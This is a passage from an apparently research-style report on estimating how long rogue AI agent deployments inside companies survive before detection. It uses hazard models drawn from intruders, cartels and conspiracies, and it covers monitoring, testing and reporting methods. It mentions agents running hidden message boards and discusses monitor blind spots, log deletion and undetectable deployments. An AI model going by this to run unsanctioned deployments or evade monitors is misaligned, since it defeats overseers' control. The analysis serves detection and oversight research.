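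Even after the correction, the formula uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the expected number of leaks, so the hazard can never exceed one a year, however many people know. Grimes calculated that a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would almost certainly come out within 3.7 years. Letting the hazard grow in proportion to the number of people would roughly halve that time.

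The headcounts are a more serious weakness. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the PRISM figure counts the entire staff of the National Security Agency, including janitors. If only 300 of them knew, p would be 100 times as high. Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts because they make people look better at keeping secrets. The estimates also depend on the start date. Dating the FBI scandal from the opening of the bureau's laboratory in 1932, instead of the first known warnings in 1992, would cut its p by a factor of more than ten.

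Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that the three cases are too different to share one rate, and that using only exposed conspiracies could make exposure look more likely than it is. The Tuskegee researchers even published their work in medical journals. Hagen also doubts that a single leak ends a conspiracy, because people often ignore or disbelieve what they hear. For example, OpenAI staff saw the agents' first message board in May, 40 days before it ended.

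Without the headcounts, the data are three endings in 37 years. That gives a hazard of 8% a year, or 0.022% a day, with a 95% interval from 0.005% to 0.05%. This estimate is very rough, but I trust it more than any that depends on p.

### The four on one scale

| Hidden operation | Figure from the data | Hazard per day | Still hidden after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intruders, all cases | Median 14 days | 5.0% | 1 in 70 million |
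| Network intruders, espionage | Median 122 days | 0.57% | 13% |
| Price-fixing cartels | At most 13–17% a year | 0.038–0.051% | 83–87% |
| Secret software flaws | 14.5% a year | 0.040% | 87% |
| Three exposed conspiracies | 3 endings in 37 years | 0.022% | 92% |
| Conspiracy of 1,000, Grimes's lowest leak rate | 0.41% a year | 0.0011% | 99.6% |

All of these figures assume a constant hazard, which is clearly wrong for the first row. In Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a tool that gives intruders a hidden way back in, the intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days, so a year of hidden access is not the one-in-70-million event that a constant hazard implies.

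Even so, the typical intruder faces about 125 times the daily hazard of a secret flaw and more than 4,000 times that of Grimes's conspiracy. A hazard of 0.19% a day gives even odds of lasting a year. Cartels, flaws and conspiracies are all well below that rate, while the typical espionage case faces three times as much. The two message boards at OpenAI faced roughly 3% a day, which is closer to the typical intruder's rate than to any of the others.

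### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the gap comes from how active each operation is. A secret flaw does nothing until somebody uses it, and a cartel may need only an occasional meeting, but an intruder has to move around on someone else's machines. Suppose an intruder takes 1,000 actions a day and a cartel meets once a month. The intruder's hazard is then about 0.005% per action, and the cartel's, at 15% a year, is about 1.4% per meeting. Each cartel meeting is therefore more than 250 times as risky as each action by the intruder.

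The number of people who know about an operation explains less about how long it stays hidden than Grimes's model suggests. Suppose 20 people know about a cartel. For leaks alone to produce a 15% yearly chance of exposure, each person would need to leak at a rate of about 0.8% a year, which is 2,000 times Grimes's lowest estimate and 33 times the highest. Either people leak far more often than Grimes assumed, or most cartels end for some other reason, such as an investigation.

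How long a secret lasts may depend more on who already knows it than on how many people do. BUSBY bought nine of its exploits from outside researchers. Seven of those became public, after an average of 521 days, compared with 6.9 years for the main group. Seven cases are too few to settle the question, but a secret that had a previous owner is plausibly harder to keep.

How long a hidden operation lasts also depends on whether anyone is looking for it. Nobody will ever fix the 13 immortal flaws, because nobody maintains the software. Most of the researchers Ablon and Bogart interviewed thought that their exploits usually stopped working because programmers changed the code, and less often because another researcher found the flaw. Intruders, by contrast, face people and software that search for them. They can last much longer where monitoring has gaps. Mandiant warns that companies that delete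 their logs after 90 days often can't work out how a long intrusion began.

### What carries over to AI agents

Network intruders are the closest comparison for a rogue deployment inside a company, because both act on computers that keep records and face security staff. The North Korean workers match especially well, because they have legitimate access and their colleagues expect to see them working. Their median of 122 days is probably a better starting point for a quiet internal deployment than the 14 days for all intruders.

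Agents work much faster, though, and the effect of their speed depends on whether the risk of detection grows with the number of actions or with time. If a human intruder takes 50 risky actions a day, the median intrusion of 14 days includes 700 of them. An agent taking 5,000 a day would reach 700 in under three and a half hours. If the risk depends on time instead, the agent would still have 14 days and could take 70,000 actions. The break-in at Hugging Face, with about 12,700 recorded actions over three days, falls between these two cases.

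AI agents also leave more evidence than cartels, which can agree on a price in an unrecorded conversation. If staff read an agent's logs and written reasoning, its hazard of detection should be far higher than a cartel's. An unsanctioned deployment also ends sooner after discovery, because a company can switch off its own machines on suspicion, while prosecutors need enough evidence for an indictment.

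Secret software flaws are a poor guide to how long a working deployment could last, because a running agent can't be as inert as a mistake in a program. A stored copy of a model's weights might be, but it isn't a deployment until someone or something runs it. The comparison is more useful for identical copies. Every computer running the same version of a program has the same flaw, so one discovery can lead to a fix for all of them. Copies of an agent that behave alike could be just as easy to find once staff know what to look for.

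In a conspiracy, however, making the members identical copies would reduce the chance of a leak. Grimes's model assumes that people leak independently. If 1,000 people each had a 1% chance of confessing, at least one almost certainly would. If 1,000 copies of a model all made the same decision, with a 1% chance of deciding to confess, the chance of any confession would still be only 1%. Real copies would fall between these extremes because they see different things. They have no friends or spouses to confide in, but the vending-machine agent that tried to contact the FBI shows that AI agents aren't always discreet.

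Most of these rates also come from periods when people did the hiding and the searching. The data on flaws end in March 2016, before language models could search code for mistakes, and Ablon and Bogart had already found that flaws discovered after 2008 became public faster than older ones. Mandiant reports that attackers and security teams both used AI in 2025, but it doesn't consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, so its 14-day median mostly reflects human intruders. AI that reads every log could raise the hazard for agents well above 5% a day, if the company gives it the right logs.

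## Can any estimate of survival be grounded in data?

Parts of a survival estimate can be grounded in data. Researchers could measure how quickly staff find a test deployment and how often agents ruin their own work, but there are no data on how long rogue deployments last when nobody finds them. Intruders, cartels and conspiracies mostly enter the records only after somebody discovers them. BUSBY's list of secret software flaws is an exception, but nobody has such a list of rogue deployments.

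### The missing cases

Statisticians call this problem truncation. Truncated deployments are missing from the data entirely, and nobody knows how many there are, whereas censored deployments are in the data but have incomplete records.

Suppose rogue deployments have been starting at a steady rate for the past 180 days, and only detection ends them, at a hazard of 0.5% a day. Their true average lifetime is 200 days. Staff have found 34% of them so far, and those lasted only 52 days on average, because a deployment that started a month ago is in the records only if staff found it within a month. If the hazard were a tenth as high, the true average would be 2,000 days, but the recorded average would rise only to 59 days. Staff would have found only 4% of the deployments, but an investigator who sees only those can't calculate that share.

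Real data would have the same problem today. If the first rogue deployments began during METR's assessment in February and March 2026, no recorded lifetime can yet exceed about ten months.

Some known cases are missing too, because companies don't publish everything they find. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that incident databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and contain too many from large, English-speaking companies.

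### What discovered cases reveal about the rest

Economists who study cartels have the same problem, and have disagreed about which way it biases their results. Bryant and Eckard suspected that cartels that get caught are shorter-lived than the rest. Others thought they last longer, because a cartel that collapses within months may never attract attention. Harrington and Wei (2017) showed in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that the bias can go either way or be absent.

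In their model, a cartel faces a constant chance of collapsing by itself and a constant chance of discovery. If these chances are the same for every cartel, the authorities catch the same share of cartels at every age, so the caught ones are a representative sample. Bias arises only when cartels differ from one another. The same holds for rogue deployments, if observers wait until all of them have ended:

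| Detection, per day | Fatal mistakes, per day | Average lifetime, all | Average lifetime, found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 42 days | 42 days |
| Half at 0.5%, half at 5% | 1% | 42 days | 31 days |
| 1% | Half at 0.5%, half at 5% | 42 days | 57 days |

In the second row, staff mostly find the deployments that are easy to detect, which are also the short-lived ones. In the third row, the most error-prone deployments usually fail through their own errors before staff can find them, so the ones found are unusually durable. An investigator who doesn't know which risk varies more can't tell whether to adjust the recorded average up or down.

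The bias was modest for American cartels. Harrington and Wei analysed 224 price-fixing cartels that began between 1960 and 1985 and lasted 5.8 years on average. They estimated that this average was at most about 15% too low or 10% too high, and that a cartel had a 17% chance of ending in any year.

That result is less reassuring for AI than it sounds, because Harrington and Wei limited how much cartels could differ. They did this to exclude a case in which some cartels face almost no risk and the average lifetime is infinite. Applied to AI, the method assumes that no deployments are nearly undetectable, but a few such deployments are what a company would worry about.

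The cartel estimate also needed decades of data. When Harrington and Wei tried cartels that began between 1985 and 2004, they learned almost nothing, because the longest-lived ones had not yet been discovered. Leaving out the 43 cartels in the older group that had lasted more than ten years had much the same effect. Using only cartels that began in even years, which left out 103, hardly changed the results. A few complete long lifetimes can therefore be more informative than many short ones, and AI agents have not existed long enough to provide any.

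Even perfect data on caught cartels would not show how many escape. Harrington and Wei point out that Bryant and Eckard's figure of about 15% a year is a cartel's chance of ending for any reason, though many economists have read it as the chance of getting caught. Discovery could therefore account for nearly all of the 15% or almost none.

Legal cartels, which nobody is trying to catch, offer a rough way to separate collapse from discovery. Harrington and Wei cite an estimate that legal cartels in Finland ended at a rate of 4% a year. If illegal American cartels collapsed by themselves equally often, their yearly chance of discovery would be about 14%. The comparison is shaky because legal cartels can settle their disputes openly. But the same approach could work better for AI, because researchers could measure how often authorised agents that run for months ruin their own operations when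 nobody is hunting them.

### Risks that depend on each other

If investigators had a complete record of when and why every deployment ended, they could calculate the overall survival curve and the share of endings due to each cause. They still could not work out how long deployments would last if agents stopped making fatal mistakes, which forecasters want to know as agents improve.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that records of the time and cause of each ending can't show whether the risks are independent. Whatever the dependence between the risks, a model that treats them as independent can fit the same records perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence of independence.

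Suppose careful agents run half of all deployments and face a daily hazard of 0.2% from detection and 0.2% from fatal mistakes. Careless agents run the other half and face 2% a day from each. About 12% of all deployments last a year, and each cause accounts for half of the endings. An investigator who assumed the two causes were independent would estimate that 34% would last a year if fatal mistakes were eliminated, but the true figure is 24%. The estimate is too high because mistakes mostly remove careless deployments, which staff would soon have found anyway.

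In Tsiatis's own example, assuming independence instead underestimates survival. The true chance of surviving to age ten with only one of two causes present is 37%, but the estimate is 14% or 0.25%, depending on how strongly the causes interact.

Extra information about each case can sometimes solve the problem. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which it does. For rogue deployments, the information might include how closely each company monitors its agents and how capable the agents are. But this would take many varied cases, and the two message boards at OpenAI aren't nearly enough. An experiment that removes one of the risks would be simpler.

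### A hazard that keeps changing

Harrington and Wei left out most recent cartels partly because the US government changed its rules in 1993 to encourage companies to confess. They could do this because they still had 26 years of data from before the change. AI companies replace their models and monitors far too often to provide such a long record under the same conditions.

Suppose the error hazard is inversely proportional to the time horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the hazard falls tenfold in a year. The average hazard over a year of steady testing would then be about four times the hazard at the end of that year.

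The detection hazard depends on both the agent and the monitor. METR had agents carry out a hidden second task alongside an assigned one while another model reviewed their actions. The reviewer's detection rate depended on the relative strength of the two models. Upgrading either model therefore makes the old measurement outdated. METR planned to repeat its wider assessment of rogue deployments in late 2026 for a similar reason.

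Better monitoring can make recorded lifetimes longer. Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Birth and Death of Cartels*, examine how to judge a change in policy when only discovered cartels are visible. As Ormosi (2011) summarises their result in *A tip of the iceberg?*, a more effective policy stops the least stable cartels from forming, so those that the authorities catch have lasted longer. If a company tightens its monitoring and then finds older deployments, that doesn't show that its monitoring has got worse.

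### The cost of proof by testing

Researchers could avoid the missing cases by running agents themselves and waiting for one to fail. If the hazard is λ a day, the chance of seeing no endings in n agent-days (one agent running for one day) is exp(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the hazard at which this chance falls to 5%:

exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0/n.

After 300 agent-days without an ending, for example, the hazard could still be as high as 1% a day. The same rule shows how much testing it would take to demonstrate that a deployment could last:

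| Target | Highest hazard allowed, per day | Agent-days needed with no endings |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds of 30 days | 2.3% | 130 |
| 90% odds of 30 days | 0.35% | 850 |
| Even odds of a year | 0.19% | 1,600 |
| 90% odds of a year | 0.029% | 10,400 |

The last row equals one agent running for 28 years. A single ending would raise the requirement to about 16,400 agent-days. Good agents would also often fail the test. If the true hazard were half the permitted 0.029%, the chance of getting through 10,400 agent-days without an ending would be only 22%.

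Running 1,000 agents at once would cut the time to about ten days, but that works only if the hazard is constant. If it instead rose linearly from zero, seeing no failures in those ten days would be consistent with only 2.5% of deployments lasting a year, rather than 90%, because no agent would have reached the more dangerous later months. The agents must also fail independently, which copies of one model may not do.

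Testing for problems that nobody has seen before takes longer still. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to decide when testers can stop looking for new types of failure. Its guarantee holds no matter how often testers check the results, whereas the 3/n rule's does not.

They tested it on records of real coding sessions, in which an AI judge had found 538 types of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of producing a new type of failure. If no session had contained any failure, the 3/n rule would have required only 30 sessions.

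The method works because the chance of seeing a new type of failure can only fall as testers see more types. Li and colleagues call the task "hopeless" if the chance can change arbitrarily from one session to the next, since past results then can't be used to predict future ones. Testers can't simply continue their earlier count when the model or working environment is new, even though this doesn't change everything.

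### What reports and evaluations record

Bouke checked whether published evidence contains what a hazard model needs. The audit covers 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. No evaluation recorded everything necessary to estimate all the hazards:

| What the evaluation recorded, at least in part | Evaluations, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent overstepped its limits or broke the task's rules | 87 |
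| Safe stopping as a full outcome of its own | 26 |
| Both of these as full outcomes | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones | 23 |
| Running out of budget separately from failure | 20 |
| Published step-by-step records | 26 |
| Whether the agent knew its budget | 10 |

The study that came closest to providing suitable data examined how hard agents think before acting. It released all 840 of its runs and separated blocked attempts from successful ones, but did not record whether agents chose to stop. The tests were also short. Stated limits among the 26 evaluations with step-by-step records include 150 turns and 9,000 seconds (two and a half hours). Even complete records of such tests would reveal little about how an agent would fare in its second month.

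Nine of the 22 incident reports don't make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules, and five don't mention whether it tried to stop. Most reports of incidents during evaluations give no detection date, so nobody can calculate how long detection took. They also describe the successful attempt without counting failed ones, so they can't show how often agents try.

One person did most of the audit, and a second reader, working independently, agreed with only 55% of the judgements about whether tasks were feasible. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report was clear enough to support any answer. Even if every doubtful answer were counted in the evaluations' favour, no evaluation would meet all the conditions.

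Bouke proposes a reporting standard to fill these gaps. Evaluators would state what counts as one attempt, how many attempts the agent gets and whether it knows the limit. They would record safe stops, exhausted budgets and blocked attempts separately, and publish step-by-step results. Incident reports would cover whether the task was possible within the rules, whether the agent had a way to stop, what allowed the action to succeed, how many agents took part, and when the event occurred, was detected and was disclosed.

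This standard would mostly help estimate how often agents overstep their limits, not how long a rogue deployment survives. But one proposed field covers what happened after an agent overstepped, including detection, recovery or a stop, and could become the basis of a survival record. Investigators would also need to know when the deployment was last active, why it ended, how many copies existed over time, and which model and monitors were in use. The report should also say if the agents were still running when observation stopped, because that case is censored.

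### Methods that could fill the gaps

| Method | What it could estimate | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Planted exercises | Detection hazard, and the time from the first sign to removal | How often real agents would stop voluntarily |
| Capture–recapture | How many findable deployments a search missed | Deployments that no search could find |
| Searches of old logs | Both hazards, for past deployments that left records | Deployments that left no usable records |
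| Repeated test runs | Error hazard | Detection hazard |
| Expert forecasts | Any hazard, as a judgement | No hazard by direct measurement |

In a planted exercise, a company runs a harmless test deployment without telling the staff who are supposed to find it. The organisers know exactly when it began, and they can count every test, including those the staff never find. They could also repair its faults, so that only detection could end it. The exercise would then measure the detection hazard directly, without assuming that the risks of detection and failure are independent.

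A few exercises could be enough to show that detection is fast, but measuring a slow detection rate precisely would take many more. If staff found all ten test deployments within 30 days, the company could be 95% confident that they would find at least 74% of similar ones in that time, which implies a detection hazard of at least 4.5% a day if the hazard is constant. If staff found none of the ten, the hazard could still be anywhere up to 1% a day.

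A real deployment might behave in ways the designers of the exercises didn't think of. Staff who expect an exercise may look harder than usual or mistake a real deployment for a test. The company would also have to repeat the exercises after each major change to its models or monitors.

In capture–recapture, a method from ecology, researchers trap some animals, mark and release them, then trap again. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. Ormosi applied a version of this to 492 firms that the European Commission had caught in cartels, 94 of them more than once. The yearly chance of detection was below 20% in all but three years between 1985 and 2005. This is an upper bound, because the method can't cover firms that the Commission never caught.

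Rogue deployments normally can't be caught twice, because staff shut them down the first time. Two teams could instead search the same records separately and compare their findings. If each found ten deployments and five were on both lists, the estimated total would be 10 × 10/5 = 20. Together the teams would have found 15, leaving about five that neither found.

But capture–recapture assumes that every deployment is equally easy to find. In Anthropic's trials, the monitors always caught eight of the 40 simulated attacks and never caught 20. Suppose each of the other 12 had a 50% chance of detection in each trial. Two trials would catch about 14 attacks each, with 11 in common, and capture–recapture would put the total at about 18 instead of 40. Ormosi mentions the same problem with animals that live where nobody can set a trap. Using two very different kinds of search would help, but the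 estimate would still leave out any deployment that both are bound to miss.

Searching old logs can find deployments that ended before anyone noticed them. The reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic found other misconduct this way. Including these deployments in the data addresses the cause of the bias. Harrington and Wei show that if the authorities eventually learn of every cartel that collapses, the average lifetime of discovered cartels is correct for all cartels, however much cartels differ. A complete search would also show how many deployments everyday monitoring had missed and how many had ended through their own mistakes.

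A search that covers only a short period also over-represents long-lived deployments, because they are more likely to be running during it. Suppose half of all deployments last ten days and half last 100. Of those running on any one day, 91% are long-lived, and the average lifetime is 92 days, compared with 55 for all deployments. Companies that delete their logs after a few months would have this problem, and they would also lose the start dates of the oldest cases.

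Thorough searches need AI to read the logs, and AI reviewers make mistakes. Li and colleagues tested a correction in which people check a sample of the AI's judgements. It reduced the number of sessions people had to label from 3,045 to 896, but raised the total number of sessions required to 8,943. Companies that already keep millions of transcripts could easily supply the extra sessions.

Researchers can estimate the error hazard from repeated test runs and, under certain assumptions, use Zhao's method to tell whether it rises as a task goes on. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* shows, with 84,540 runs, that step-by-step hazards can be estimated on a large scale, although it followed only one kind of ending. To help estimate survival, tests would have to last for weeks, let agents make mistakes they can't undo, and record which mistakes were fatal. Bouke suggests running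 the same test with different budgets, with and without telling the agent its limit, because an agent may behave differently as it nears a limit it has been told about.

Without measurements, expert judgement is the only option, and METR's assessment of rogue deployments already relies on it. Antitrust lawyers have long made similar guesses about cartels. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* collected the published opinions, and most of the estimates were that authorities uncover between 10% and 33% of cartels.

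Data on caught cartels can't show what share of all cartels the authorities uncover, but such expert opinions can supply an estimate. If a cartel has a 17% chance of ending each year, and the authorities uncover 10% to 33% of all cartels, the yearly chance of discovery is about 2% to 6%. That is far below the usual figure of 15%, but it is no more reliable than the opinions behind it, and the experts learned most of what they know from caught cartels.

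Experts on AI have had even less chance to learn from their mistakes, because nobody can check a forecast about deployments that stay hidden. Planted exercises could also help with this by having forecasters predict how long staff will take to find each test deployment. Companies could then give more weight to the forecasters whose predictions were accurate.
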